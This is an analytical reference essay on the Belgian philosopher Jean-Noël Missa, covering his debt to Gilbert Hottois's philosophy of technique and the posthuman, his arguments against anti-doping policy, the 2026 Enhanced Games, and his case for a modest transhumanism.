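# Jean-Noël Missa on transhumanism, the posthuman and technological futures

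## Missa, Hottois and the question of transhumanism up to 2002

Jean-Noël Missa is a Belgian physician and philosopher who writes about the use of medicine and technology to change human beings and what the species might become as a result. He is a research director at the FNRS, the Belgian national fund for scientific research, and professor of the history and philosophy of the biomedical sciences at the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB). He listed those posts in 2023, when he contributed a chapter on science fiction and transhumanism to Lassalas and Borges's *Ce que le cinéma dit (ou ne dit pas) de la bioéthique* (2023), a French collection on film, bioethics and law. ULB's undated inventory entry *MISSA Jean-Noël* lists him as head of its Center for Interdisciplinary Research in Bioethics (CRIB). He is also a full member of the Académie royale de Belgique, where in June 2022 he delivered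 his *Éloge de Gilbert Hottois* (2022), a eulogy of the philosopher who had taught him.

Missa sets out much of his thinking about the far future in commentary on the books of Gilbert Hottois (1946–2019), and it is not always obvious which of the two holds a given view. They met in 1985. Missa recalls in *Gilbert Hottois y “Species Technica”* (2021) that he was finishing medical school and went to Hottois's office for the exam in a survey course on philosophy, where they discussed Anselm's proof of the existence of God. He went on to work under Hottois's direction and later at his side. They co-edited the *Nouvelle encyclopédie de bioéthique* (2001), which has 250 entries by 120 contributors over 922 large pages, according to Boladeras's obituary *Gilbert Hottois (29/03/1946 - 16/03/2019)* (2021).

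Hottois and Missa are most often named together in connection with transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use science and technology to improve human capacities beyond their present limits. A posthuman is a descendant or successor of humanity so changed, or so artificial, that it may no longer count as human. Hottois and Missa use "trans/posthumanism" for the whole range of ideas about transforming or succeeding the species. Bioconservatism is the opposing view that human nature, or the natural human body, should be protected from technological alteration.

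In Missa's 2021 account, the word "transhumanism" goes back to Julian Huxley, but the movement began to develop only in the 1960s and 1970s, with thinkers such as Robert Ettinger and F. M. Esfandiary, known as FM-2030. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the libertarian Extropians in 1992. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which had a more social programme and has used the name Humanity+ since 2006. The movement grew considerably in the United States and Britain during the 1990s but remained little known in French-speaking countries. Hottois, who came to the question differently, had by then been writing about the transformation of the human species for some twenty years.

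### Hottois's philosophy of technique

Hottois came to love science fiction at the age of ten or twelve. He began a degree in Romance philology at ULB in 1963, then took up philosophy in search of truth and meaning. He was disappointed to find that many philosophers wrote chiefly about language. In his 1976 doctoral thesis, he called this an "inflation of language" that affected English-, French- and German-speaking philosophy alike. He proposed that philosophers had retreated into discourse because they could not, or would not, think about a world that science and technology were remaking. He had made a similar complaint about Marxism in a 1972 student article, asking why a revolutionary programme should take the natural, biological individual for granted and leave out a "concrete" transformation of human beings and their needs.

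The complaint rests on a distinction between technique and symbol. A symbol (a word, a theory, a rite) refers to a thing and gives it a meaning, whereas a technique acts on the thing. A biologist changes an embryo by editing its genome, but not by describing the genome. Hottois therefore calls technique the "other" of language. He thinks philosophers are wrong to treat technique as one more part of culture to be interpreted. Missa introduces this doctrine with the verb "shows" rather than the more neutral "claims", so he evidently accepts it.

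"Technoscience" is Hottois's word for modern science as an activity that remakes the world as well as describing it. The philosopher Rafael Capurro (1987) gives an early account in English, independent of Missa, in *Technics, Ethics, and the Question of Phenomenology*. On Capurro's reading, earlier instruments applied theory and stayed subordinate to it, but in technoscience technique has become primary and science itself has become a way of operating on things. Hottois therefore rejects the assumptions that technique belongs wholly to the human world, that it is an instrument in human hands, and that a theory could encompass its whole development.

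Hottois calls that development "techno-evolution", by analogy with biological evolution. He means an autonomous process that takes over from natural selection and is about as blind. It changes human beings too, and he uses the name *species technica* for humanity as a species with no fixed essence that technology can remake. In *Le signe et la technique* ("Sign and technique"), the 1984 book that made his reputation, he defines this species as "a plastic knot of possibilities that cannot be anticipated because they are technical".

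The idea goes back to Hottois's thesis. The sentence in which he first used "techno-science" also contains "transhuman", and "posthuman" and "abhuman" appear elsewhere in the text. He told Boladeras that he had preferred "abhuman" because it seemed to carry fewer value judgements, and that he had invented all of these words because philosophical literature lacked them. Other writers were using some of them outside philosophy, but his remark is consistent with his having worked without any contact with the transhumanist movement.

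The opacity of the future is the claim that nobody can foresee the long-term results of technoscience. It is already very hard to guess which inventions will come directly out of present-day research. Later techniques will depend on science and technology that nobody has yet worked out, and we would need that knowledge now to describe their effects. Hottois liked to ask what will have become of man in a million years, and held that no answer was satisfactory. In his thesis he called this limit the "cosmic wall" and explored it by drawing on Stanisław Lem, Arthur C. Clarke and Carl Sagan. In 1984 he renamed it "black transcendence", because the future lies beyond us, as God does in religious thought, but no religious or philosophical symbol sheds any light on it. Capurro adds that Hottois did not intend the phrase as a disguised theology.

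Missa himself holds at least part of this thesis. In his 2021 article, he attributes to Hottois the view that the biological transformation of human beings will be slow, subject to trial and error, and unpredictable by nature. That attribution could be the translator's, since the article appeared in Spanish translation. In his 2023 chapter for Lassalas and Borges, Missa makes the same statement as his own in the introduction, before he discusses Hottois.

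### Toffler and the middle way

In *Future Shock*, the American futurist Alvin Toffler argued hopefully that science was giving humanity the means to influence its own evolution, and that humanity should therefore take charge of that evolution consciously. Hottois thought this naive. To take charge, he argued, people would have to know in advance what a given experiment on human beings would lead to and what forms it would produce. They cannot know this because technoscience is inventive, so the mastery Toffler hoped for is an illusion.

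Hottois has a further reason, which concerns humanity's ability to steer more than the direction it would take. Toffler pictures humanity standing outside the process and directing it, whereas for Hottois humanity is the product and vehicle of technical change, never "the director, the author or the subject". The moral categories humanity would steer by belong to the human form of life, and Hottois doubts that anyone can use them to judge a future that may lead to something no longer human.

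This reasoning is strong against a plan for the remote future of the species, but much weaker against steering by short steps, in which people try a technique on a small scale, watch the result, and then continue or stop. Doctors run trials of new drugs because they do not know the outcome. Hottois himself conceded something of the kind in a second, smaller book of 1984, *Pour une éthique dans un univers technicien* ("For an ethics in a technological universe"). Missa reports that Hottois grants there that human beings keep some power to slow or encourage technoscientific development, and that the autonomy of science does not simply abolish ethical choice. Hottois also moves from the theoretical question of what will become of man in a million years to a practical one, "What are we going to do with man?", which calls for answers soon.

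Hottois considers three answers: trying everything technoscience makes possible, conserving natural man, or trying some possibilities and refusing others, according to criteria still to be settled. He regards the first two as oversimplifications and chooses the third, which he calls the way of prudence.

Hottois rejects both trying everything and conserving human nature as it is, for reasons that follow from the rest of his philosophy. Trying everything means following what he calls the "an-ethical" imperative of technique. He argues in *Le signe et la technique* that this can only lead humanity into a world where moral experience no longer exists. Conservation assumes a stable human nature, which is incompatible with the idea of species technica. He had ended his 1976 thesis by placing man's ultimate dignity in the audacity and risk of negating his own nature, though he added that he said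 this without exaltation.

Hottois's criterion for the middle way is the preservation of the ethical sense, the feeling that human beings have value because they are the source of all value. He prefers it to "the good", which he finds vague and misleading. Capurro observed that Hottois roots this choice in life and in care for other people but gives it no ultimate foundation. He also objected that Hottois criticises human-centred thinking yet still treats man as a being to be preserved through his values, and asked why humanity should not be "overcome", as Nietzsche proposed.

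The two books of 1984 are in tension, but the objection is less damaging than it looks. On Missa's summary of the criterion, Hottois wants to preserve a capacity to value, and that capacity is not tied to the unaltered human body. A modified descendant that still cared about persons would meet the criterion. The more serious weakness is practical, because the criterion rules out very little and a hospital or legislature could not use it to tell an acceptable intervention from an unacceptable one.

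Hottois spent much of the next two decades on such questions. He founded CRIB with the biologist Charles Susanne in 1986, and sat on the Belgian national bioethics committee and the European Commission's ethics group. In that work he favoured what he called pragmatic consensus, in which people agree on common rules while keeping their different beliefs, and can reopen the debate later. By 2002 he described the task as negotiating the changes so as to cause the least suffering and open the most possibilities for fulfilment.

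### The dialogue printed with the novel

That last phrase comes from the long postface to Hottois's science-fiction novel *Species Technica*. The postface is titled *Dialogue autour de Species Technica vingt ans plus tard* ("Dialogue on Species Technica twenty years later"), and Hottois presented it as an exchange with Missa that lasted from the summer to the winter of 2001. He had written the novel in about a fortnight in 1981, when he felt that he had said all he could as a philosopher. It follows a Brussels philosopher who discovers a secret project to build humanity's successor. Hottois found no publisher for it in the 1980s. He published it with the postface in 2002, in a series he edited at the Paris publisher Vrin.

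In it, Missa briefly describes the transhumanist movement and asks what Hottois thinks of its positions. Hottois replies that he did not know the movement, "not even its existence", but recognises from Missa's description questions he had been working on since the late 1970s. He mentions the relation to Enlightenment humanism and the challenge to the "therapeutic paradigm", the assumption that medicine exists to treat illness and not to improve the healthy. "You yourself speak of a certain simplism and a naive optimism", he writes to Missa, and says he fully shares that impression. He calls himself more cautious than the transhumanists, though not out of fear. The prospects seem to him far more complex, ambivalent, distant and slow than these "candidates for transhumanity" suppose. But he does not condemn their enthusiasm wholesale, and allows that they may be the true idealists of tomorrow.

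Missa reread the exchange in 2019, while preparing a lecture in Hottois's memory, and has since warned readers about it. He says in Lassalas and Borges that Hottois asked him to reread the novel and send some questions, which he did by e-mail, but that the two never had a real, sustained dialogue. Hottois made up many of the questions he printed under Missa's name. Others are authentic, and Missa confirms that the question on transhumanism is one of them.

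The confirmation establishes that Missa knew of the movement in 2001 and thought it worth raising with Hottois, but not how he described it. The charge of simplism and naive optimism is known only from Hottois's reply, which Missa quotes in full without reprinting the e-mail it answered. The reply also begins with "No", which is a slightly odd response to a question that asks what Hottois thinks. Hottois may have reworked the exchange, or Missa may have shortened it when quoting it.

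Still, there are fair grounds for accepting that the criticism was Missa's. He has reproduced the passage more than once, in articles where he corrected the record on other points, and he has never disowned it. His later tone is also consistent with it. In the 2021 article he calls the transhumanists' enthusiasm for technology unlimited and ends a list of their promises with "of course, indescribable happiness", which is mildly ironic about how the movement sells itself but compatible with sympathy for its aims. Unless Missa has confirmed them, the other questions in the *Dialogue* are evidence of what Hottois wanted someone to ask him and cannot be taken as statements of Missa's views.

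Missa also writes in Lassalas and Borges that his question very probably revived Hottois's interest in trans/posthumanism. Some of that revival was already under way. Hottois had decided to publish the novel before he asked for questions about it, and in an outline of his career he marked the years from 2000 as a return towards science fiction. But he had never heard of the organised movement, and Missa's e-mail is the only recorded prompt for his interest in it. If the question had an effect, it was slow to show. The earliest of the books on transhumanism that Missa credits to Hottois dates from 2014, although Missa later judged that Hottois had been a transhumanist thinker all along.

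## Enhancement medicine and doping in sport, 2009 to 2026

The "therapeutic paradigm" that Hottois mentioned in the *Dialogue* had become one of Missa's subjects by the end of the 2000s. In 2009 he and Laurence Perbal edited *Enhancement. Éthique et philosophie de la médecine d'amélioration* (Vrin). Enhancement medicine (*médecine d'amélioration*) uses drugs and medical techniques to improve healthy people rather than treat illness. *Le dopage pragmatique* (Geeraerts, 2026), a master's thesis in ethics at the Université catholique de Louvain, still cites the volume in its opening paragraph.

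Missa soon applied the idea to doping. Missa (2011), in the *Journal international de bioéthique*, argues that enhancement medicine is a new medical paradigm, in which people expect doctors to improve performance as well as restore health. He calls the gradual blurring of the line between therapy and enhancement the most spectacular and troublesome part of this change. Missa (2015), in *Le sport de compétition, laboratoire de la médecine d’amélioration*, a paper he gave at a seminar on transhumanism in Bogotá, traces the blurring to drugs that began as treatments, including amphetamines, corticosteroids, growth hormone and erythropoietin (EPO). EPO stimulates red blood cell production, and doctors prescribe it to some dialysis patients and to people with severe anaemia. Professional cyclists were taking it by about 1990.

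These examples show that the same drug can be used for both treatment and enhancement, but the two purposes are still easy to tell apart when one user is an anaemic patient and the other is a cyclist preparing for the Tour de France. The distinction is harder to draw for ageing, which Missa comes to through research on muscle.

### Sport as a laboratory

Se-Jin Lee, a molecular biologist at Johns Hopkins, identified the function of myostatin, a protein that stops muscles from growing. In work published in 1997, Lee inactivated the myostatin gene in mice, and the animals developed greatly enlarged muscles. A year later H. Lee Sweeney, a physiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, reported a similar result in mice genetically altered to produce IGF-1, a growth factor that helps build muscle. The American press called these animals "Schwarzenegger mice".

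Both scientists then heard from volunteers. Missa relates that patients with muscle diseases wrote to Lee, as did athletes and bodybuilders who wanted to try gene therapy on themselves. A sprinter was among the first to contact Sweeney. An American football coach and a wrestling coach each offered a whole team for the experiment. Sweeney recalled that some athletes were still willing after hearing it was dangerous.

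Missa expects competitive sport to become one of the main laboratories of enhancement. Athletes have strong reasons to try a technique early and will accept risks that most healthy people would refuse. He reports Sweeney's view that a safe treatment against age-related muscle loss would be very hard to keep from athletes, and asks on what grounds anyone could deny it to them. The line between treatment and enhancement is unclear here because the treatment would prevent a decline that happens to everyone.

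The evidence that many athletes would take such risks is weaker than the anecdotes suggest. Missa quotes Ted Friedmann, an American gene therapy specialist, who said that polls found most athletes willing to give up twenty years of life for an Olympic gold medal. The Conversation's *Enhanced Games* (2026), an article written with an expert group at the French health research institute Inserm, contrasts two surveys. In 1984 Goldman and colleagues reported that half of the elite athletes they asked would take a drug that guaranteed success and killed them within five years. When Connor and colleagues revisited the question in 2013, only 1% accepted. A coach's offer to volunteer a team is also not evidence that its members consent, and Missa's later argument depends heavily on the athlete's free choice.

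Sport under prohibition is also a poor laboratory for studying enhancement. Missa himself describes a vast experiment that athletes and their suppliers have so far conducted in secret. They have no reason to record doses and side effects for others, so much of what the experiment could teach is lost.

### The case against anti-doping policy

Sports authorities founded the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 1999, after the Festina team's doping scandal at the 1998 Tour de France. Missa proposes to treat its policy as a large social experiment and to judge the results by two criteria, low risk to athletes' health and fair competition. WADA is his most visible target, but he notes that it largely applies an approach the Council of Europe developed earlier.

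Missa's main charge is that WADA cannot enforce its own rules. The American anti-doping agency's inquiry into Lance Armstrong's team indicated that most Tour de France riders in the early 2000s took banned substances. When laboratories developed a test for EPO in 2000, riders went back to blood transfusions, which were very hard to detect. Victor Conte, who ran the Californian company Balco, supplied athletes with a synthetic steroid that no laboratory was looking for, and had them tested privately before competitions so that the official controls would find nothing. The authorities learned of the steroid only because a coach sent them a syringe containing traces of it. Missa argues that the winner in such a system is often "the best cheater" and that an athlete who obeys the rules is at a disadvantage.

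He adds that the policy contradicts the purpose of elite sport, because officials ask athletes to surpass themselves but forbid some of the means of doing so. Under WADA's code, doping is contrary to the essence of the sporting spirit. Missa replies that doping belongs to the history and logic of competition. He cites cycling, where amphetamines were the basic drug of the postwar peloton and the Tour's co-director wrote in 1965 that a rider who did not dope was doomed to defeat. This history is a good answer to anyone who thinks sport was once pure. It is a weaker answer to the code, which is about what athletes ought to value, because a common practice can still be bad.

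Missa also describes WADA's outlook as naturalist and close to bioconservatism. He argues that competitive sport is deeply unequal and that a ban on doping preserves one kind of inequality by rewarding the athletes with the best natural endowment. Geeraerts cites Missa's 2020 book *Le dopage est-il éthique ?* for the related point that nobody deserves their genetic luck. The standard example is the Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta, whose unusual genome gave him extra red blood cells, much as EPO would have. His case makes it harder to say what is wrong with EPO itself. But legal doping would not remove the inequality, since an athlete with Mäntyranta's genes could take the drugs too.

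The policy's side effects, which Missa calls perverse, fall under four headings:

- **Privacy.** Athletes must report their whereabouts so that testers can arrive unannounced. Under the rule he cites, three missed tests or reporting failures in eighteen months count as an offence. Sixty-five Belgian athletes went to court over the intrusion.
- **Criminalisation.** The sprinter Marion Jones received a six-month prison sentence. The Italian climber Marco Pantani, excluded from the 1999 Giro two days before a near-certain victory, died in 2004, and Missa finds it plausible that hounding by prosecutors and the press was a main cause.
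- **Clandestine use.** Athletes who must hide their doping often take drugs without a doctor, and only the richest can pay for private medical advice.
- **Rewritten results.** The women's 100 metres at the Sydney Olympics has no gold medallist, and the Tours of 1999 to 2005 have no winner. Bjarne Riis, who admitted doping, kept the 1996 title.

These points don't all count equally against WADA. Jones went to prison under American criminal law for lying to federal investigators. The claim about Pantani is conjecture. The point about clandestine use matters most because it bears directly on health, one of Missa's two criteria.

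Even there the evidence is mixed. *Pour vivre plus vieux, vivons dopés?* (Lambert 2026), an article in the Belgian weekly *Moustique*, reports figures that the French sports doctor Jean-Pierre de Mondenard has compiled on Tour riders. The 128 who died between 2022 and 2025 had lived 82 years and 10 months on average, against 75 years and 8 months for French men who died in 2024. A French study of 2013 found a similar advantage of 6.3 years. Mondenard concludes that doping did no measurable harm overall, but fitness and a careful diet could hide real harm, and no serious study has separated the effects. The figures weaken both the claim that doping is a health disaster and the claim that driving it underground has been one.

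### What Missa recommends

In the 2015 article, Missa is more cautious about remedies than about the faults of current policy. He attributes to others the argument that legal, medically supervised doping would make athletes safer, and mentions the bioethicists Bengt Kayser, Alexandre Mauron, Andy Miah and Julian Savulescu in this connection. He himself says that supervised use of some enhancements seems the policy most consistent with elite sport, and that people should examine this option. He thinks the worst outcome would be to have no debate and keep a policy that fails on both health and fairness.

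He also states the main drawback of legalisation, which is that athletes who do not want to dope would have to start or give up competing. He thinks no policy is fully satisfactory and the choice depends on which bad effects a society prefers to avoid. But he doubts there is a choice, because he feels that some biotechnological enhancement in sport is impossible to prevent. He compares anti-doping with the old ideal of amateurism, which lost ground in the 1970s as sport became a business. The comparison may prove right as a forecast, but it does not show that the change would be good for athletes.

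Legalisation also has an enforcement problem, which the article does not fully address. If doctors may supervise only "certain forms" of enhancement, some drugs and doses remain forbidden, and an athlete who wants an advantage over rivals on the permitted programme has the same reason to cheat as before. In *Des jeux augmentés, le sport diminué*, an article in the French review *Études*, Bourg (2026) predicts that a black market would survive for this reason, for instance in drugs still under trial. Removing every limit would end the cheating but would also abandon the aim of protecting health. Missa could reasonably reply that a short list of truly dangerous practices would be easier to police than WADA's long one, although his own account of Balco suggests how hard even a short list might be to enforce.

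In *Biotechnology and the future of sport*, Missa (2015) briefly analyses enhancement in present-day sport, then turns to fiction to explore the longer run. He pretends to have found a manuscript in his university library, written just after the Brussels Olympics of 2144. Its unknown author, probably a philosopher and historian of sport, looks back on how sport developed through the twenty-first century and into the twenty-second. The paper is subtitled "a scenario", and the fictional form lets Missa follow one possible path in detail without presenting it as a prediction. This suits someone who shares at least part of Hottois's view that the future is opaque.

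### The Enhanced Games

The first Enhanced Games, a competition in swimming, athletics and weightlifting that allows doping, took place much sooner, in Las Vegas in May 2026, and had some of the features Missa had discussed. The Australian lawyer Aron D'Souza co-founded the project, and its investors included Peter Thiel and Donald Trump Jr. According to Bourg, the rules allowed any substance that doctors can legally prescribe in the United States, with no limit on dose, and required medical tests before and after the event. The Conversation traces D'Souza's arguments to Savulescu. Missa had made several of the same criticisms of WADA, but the sources do not connect him with the organisers.

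The organisers promised a series of world records. Muller (2026) reports the results in *Enhanced Games*, written for the German broadcaster DW. By the organisers' count, 38 of the 42 participants had doped under medical supervision over eight weeks. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, faster than the official record of 20.88, and earned a bonus of $1 million. World sports bodies do not recognise the time. The American sprinter Fred Kerley, who said he was drug-free, won the 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, slower than both Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 and his own best of 9.76.

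Gkolomeev set the only record in 22 events, according to Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026). The Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* (2026) reports that he set it in the last race of the night and that three "clean" athletes won their events.

These results give little support to the idea that drugs are now the main route to new records. Gkolomeev also wore a synthetic suit that the Olympics ban, so nobody can say how much of the 0.07 seconds came from the drugs. The Australian Cameron McEvoy had set the official record only two months earlier, under ordinary rules. But the programme lasted only eight weeks and the field had only 42 people, so the event does not show that doping has little effect either.

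As a medical experiment, the Enhanced Games were not much better than clandestine doping. The Conversation reports that the Inserm experts could not assess the health effects because they did not know the doping protocols. The event worked more clearly as advertising. Its parent company sells many of the same substances to the public. After losing $61.9 million in the second quarter, the company decided to put more resources into supplements, telehealth and smaller events, according to Front Office Sports' *Enhanced Games Parent Company Posts $62M Loss After Debut Event* (2026). This is a commercial version of the move from sport to general enhancement medicine that Missa had anticipated.

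### Doping compared with dangerous sports

Missa discussed the Games in an interview with *Le Figaro*, which is known through *La gloire ou la vie ?*, an article by the French writer Henri Quantin on the website Aleteia (Quantin, 2026). Quantin quotes one sentence of the interview and summarises the rest, and he wrongly calls Missa a Swiss philosopher. According to Quantin, Missa is not convinced by the two usual reasons for banning doping, fairness and health. Missa argues that repeated scandals show the ban does not secure fairness. He points out that cyclists who want to win must descend mountain passes at 90 kilometres an hour, and concludes that the health argument fails once we accept sports as dangerous as cycling, alpine skiing and boxing. Quantin does not report any endorsement of the Games by Missa.

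Missa had already made this comparison in the 2015 article, where he recalled that the Italian champions Fausto Coppi and Gino Bartali each lost a brother to a cycling accident, and asked whether we should therefore ban the sport. He presented this as an objection to paternalism, since athletes are informed adults who can weigh risks for themselves. This objection is in tension with his use of health as a criterion. He can reconcile the two if he treats health as a reason to prefer one policy to another but never as a sufficient reason to overrule an adult's choice.

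Quantin objects that it is absurd to risk one's life for a performance that has no purpose beyond itself. Missa can easily reply that this applies to a reckless descent as much as to a drug, which Quantin accepts by extending the objection to sporting feats with or without EPO. A more specific objection would be that speed is part of downhill skiing, whereas steroids add a danger the sport doesn't need. Missa could answer that biomedical preparation is already part of elite training. He could also repeat a question from the ski champion Bode Miller, related by Quantin, about whether a drug that improved concentration would not make a descent at 150 kilometres an hour safer.

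Miller's question is a fair challenge to a blanket ban, but it covers only drugs that make the sport less dangerous. It does not apply to anabolic steroids, which a pharmacist quoted by Bourg describes as carcinogenic. Sports bodies also accept some dangers while reducing others, for example by requiring helmets, so tolerating fast descents does not oblige them to tolerate every further risk. The comparison shows that health cannot justify banning all doping, though it could still justify banning the more harmful drugs.

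The effect on other athletes is a more serious difficulty. Bourg expects legalisation to spread doping almost at once, because anyone who hoped to win would have to dope. Missa had conceded this in 2015. Missa can reply that the pressure already exists under prohibition, and his account of young cyclists who gave in one step at a time supports him. He can add that dangerous sports create the same pressure, since a rider who brakes on a descent loses to one who does not. A separate competition such as the Enhanced Games is another possible answer, because it leaves athletes free to compete elsewhere without drugs. But someone would have to keep those other events clean, and Missa's central complaint is that WADA cannot do so.

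Money complicates the appeal to free choice. The trade publication SGI Europe put the prize purse at $7.5 million, part of about $25 million in total pay to athletes, and each winner received $250,000. Quantin quotes Kagan Ducker, an exercise scientist at Curtin University, who considers it deeply unethical to offer such sums to athletes with low incomes because it draws disadvantaged people into paid research. Quantin reports this with some irony, as an example of a morality limited to talk of inequality and markets, but it is the best of the three objections to Missa's comparison. Missa's case against paternalism assumes that the athlete can weigh the risk and refuse, and a large enough payment makes refusal harder for someone who is poor.

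Missa could point out that boxing also pays people to accept injury, and that poorer athletes now dope without the doctors their richer rivals can afford. The prizes in Las Vegas did not depend on doping either, if Kerley was drug-free as he said. Geeraerts complains that both sides of the doping debate treat the athlete as an abstract figure making a moral choice, and neglect pay and job security. This is only partly fair to Missa, who wrote in 2015 that a cyclist who took no drugs could expect his team not to renew his contract. But that observation counts against his claim that athletes choose freely. His argument from consequences is stronger, but it requires evidence that such a cyclist would be healthier, and under less pressure, if doping were legal.

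## The case for a cautious transhumanism, 2015 to 2022

Missa's work on doping deals mostly with drugs that athletes already take. The *Encyclopédie du trans/posthumanisme*, which he edited with Hottois and Laurence Perbal for Vrin in 2015, extends much further into the future. Its subtitle, *L'humain et ses préfixes* ("The human and its prefixes"), refers to the many words French can form by adding a prefix to "human", such as abhuman, subhuman, transhuman and posthuman.

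According to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, the editors wanted to combine conceptual analysis, technical extrapolation and speculative imagination without confusing them. The first part covers the philosophical debate, with entries on the vocabulary of the main trans/posthumanist authors and their direct critics. The part on technoscience and enhancement medicine distinguishes between existing practices, probable developments and pure speculation. The last part covers the arts, especially science fiction. Ethical questions appear throughout but do not dominate.

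The synopsis presents enhancement as a continuation of Enlightenment humanism, but warns that transhumanism may turn, suddenly or imperceptibly, into posthumanism, which it says "flirts with nihilism". The resulting beings would descend from us but be as foreign to us as we are to fossil forms of life.

### Besnier's objection

Philosophers writing in French had paid transhumanism little attention, and most of those who discussed it opposed it. Deprez (2018), reviewing a later book by Hottois for the online journal *La Vie des idées*, gives two examples. Jean-Michel Besnier, in *Demain les posthumains* (2009), saw transhumanism as a return of gnostic dualism, the ancient belief that the spirit is a prisoner of the body. Éric Sadin, in *L'humanité augmentée* (2013), saw it as a digitisation of life.

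Besnier's main objection is that trans/posthumanists are not the heirs of the Enlightenment, because they break with its idea of progress. According to the foreword to the published talk, Besnier (2023), written by his host at the Institut Diderot, a French think tank, Enlightenment progress preserves humanity's chances, whereas trans/posthumanists hope for the end of the human and dream of getting rid of language, the body and even consciousness. Besnier fears that posthumanism has a future and is sure that it is not a desirable one. The objection has force, because an improvement has to benefit someone, and it is hard to say who benefits from a change that leaves no human beings.

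One possible answer is historical. Missa (2013), in *Biodiversité, philosophie transhumaniste et Avenir de l'homme*, goes back to Condorcet, the Enlightenment philosopher of progress, who held that human beings can be perfected indefinitely. Condorcet acknowledged that he had assumed only people's existing natural faculties, and asked how much more they might hope for if those faculties could improve too. Missa concludes that transhumanism is "the humanism of the Enlightenment plus technologies". But he also finds the same Promethean outlook in the eugenicists and in the communist idea of the New Man, so this ancestry does little to recommend transhumanism. Besnier could also accept the ancestry and reply that the improved people Condorcet imagined would still be human.

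Hottois, by contrast, held that transhumanism can be a humanism, as long as nobody defines the human narrowly and humanists take evolution and technoscience into account. This comes close to settling the matter by definition, because his disagreement with Besnier is about whether a radically altered descendant still counts as human.

A better reply would be that keeping humanity as it is does not guarantee its survival. Missa recalls in the 2013 article that five mass extinctions in the past 440 million years each destroyed between 60 and 90 per cent of species. A species that does not change may die out. This weakens Besnier's contrast between preserving humanity and ending it, but only over very long periods. It gives no reason to start altering people this century. The editors could add that the dream of discarding the body belongs to one wing of the movement and has little to do with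 taking a drug to keep one's muscles in old age.

### Was Hottois a transhumanist?

Missa's two tributes to Hottois, the 2021 article and the 2022 eulogy, share much of their wording. In both, he calls Hottois a transhumanist philosopher from adolescence to his last breath. In the article, he also says that Hottois must count as one of the movement's pioneers.

Missa bases this on Hottois's 1976 thesis and *Le signe et la technique*, in which Hottois was one of the first philosophers to speak of the transhuman and to theorise the long-term transformation of human beings. His other main evidence is a sentence from Hottois's last book on the subject, in which Hottois wagers that "ethically conscious" anthropotechnics (technology applied to human beings) is the best long-term option for the species and its descendants.

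"Pioneer of the movement" is the weakest part of the claim. Missa finds it astonishing that Hottois had not heard of the movement by 2002, but still calls him a pioneer. He also doesn't show that any transhumanist had read Hottois by then. Robert Ettinger and F. M. Esfandiary had published their main transhumanist books in 1972 and 1973, before the thesis. Hottois is more accurately described as a precursor who reached some of the movement's ideas independently.

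Missa's claim that Hottois was a transhumanist all his life also goes beyond the evidence. Hottois wrote that there was "nothing philosophical" in his boyhood reading, although in one of his own early stories human beings are robots invented by extraterrestrials. The thesis is better evidence, but Missa strengthens its closing line. As he first quotes it, man's ultimate dignity is "seeking" to assert itself in the audacity and risk of negating his nature, which could simply describe a tendency. When he cites the line again as proof, in the eulogy, he writes that this dignity "must seek" to assert itself there, which turns the description into a recommendation. A bookseller's summary of a hostile book, Lavoisier's *Gilbert Hottois et l'ontologie humaine*, places trans/posthumanism in Hottois's "second scientific life". The summary is slight evidence, but its dating fits the texts better than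 Missa's.

Hottois's distaste for activism is less of a problem. Missa acknowledges it, and writes that the early work treats the theme as a question about the far future and not as a short-term ideology. Someone can believe that people should be free to enhance themselves without campaigning for it, and by the end of his career Hottois held something like this view. One heading in *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes* (Hottois, 2017) describes an optimism that is "non-utopian and aware of the risks", and another refers to "the least risky hypothesis".

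Hottois's wager that changing human beings is the best bet may seem odd, since he thought nobody could foresee the results. He would probably answer that staying the same is also a bet. Environments change and species die out, so a species able to alter itself has more ways to survive than one that cannot. On this reading, Hottois compares two general strategies and does not need to predict where either leads. But the same technology may create new ways to die out, and nobody can weigh that danger against the extra flexibility when the future is opaque. The phrase "ethically conscious" is meant to limit the danger, but it depends on the ethical prudence that Hottois had found so hard to make precise in 1984.

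### Modest and utopian transhumanism

Both tributes contrast two ways of being a transhumanist. Much transhumanist talk is short-term, and Missa writes that anyone who adopts this outlook falls into the trap of an "ideological, militant and utopian" trans/posthumanism. The alternative is a "modest and prudent" transhumanism whose adherents think on the scale of biological and cosmic evolution. Hottois expected the far trans/posthuman future to differ from us as much as we differ from the life forms of the Palaeozoic, which ended about 250 million years ago. People who take such periods seriously lose the illusion that humanity is the centre of things and see how vulnerable the species is.

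The contrast rests on two separate arguments, one of which is about time. Someone who thinks in millions of years will not expect the decisive change within their own lifetime, so they have less reason to campaign for it. But a long view does not guarantee modesty, since a person can be as utopian about the year one million as about 2050. Short-term predictions also have the advantage that people can check them.

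The argument from the nature of research is stronger. Contemporary technoscience is empirical, laborious and provisional, so results come slowly and often need correcting. This is a reason to distrust anyone who promises a transformed humanity by a given date, and to try changes in small steps. The argument is also useful in medicine now, whereas the perspective of millions of years doesn't help a doctor decide whether to supervise an athlete's use of EPO. *Esquisse d’une caractérisation philosophique du transhumanisme* (2015), an essay in the journal *Éthique, politique, religions*, is similarly cautious. It avoids "short-term prophecy" and treats transhumanism as a possible new philosophy of technology and evolution.

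It is hard to tell how much of this is Missa's own view. In the Spanish text of 2021, the passage on the long term opens with "According to Hottois", which may again be the translator's wording. The French eulogy has almost the same passage without those words, so the requirement to think in the long term reads as Missa's own. In both versions he moves between quotation, paraphrase and comment without marking the change. The comparison with the Palaeozoic is certainly Hottois's because it is in quotation marks, but the warning against militant utopianism is not quoted and could be from either of them.

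The 2013 article is useful because Missa wrote it in his own name about the movement as a whole. In it he already distinguishes the short time of history from the long time of geology. He calls the future impossible to anticipate, as Hottois did, yet he also feels that the technoscientific transformation of human beings is "almost inevitable". These are compatible if he means that some change is coming but nobody can say what form it will take. He adds that we must not neglect the dangers of enhancement medicine, especially if it leads to the self-directed evolution that transhumanists advocate.

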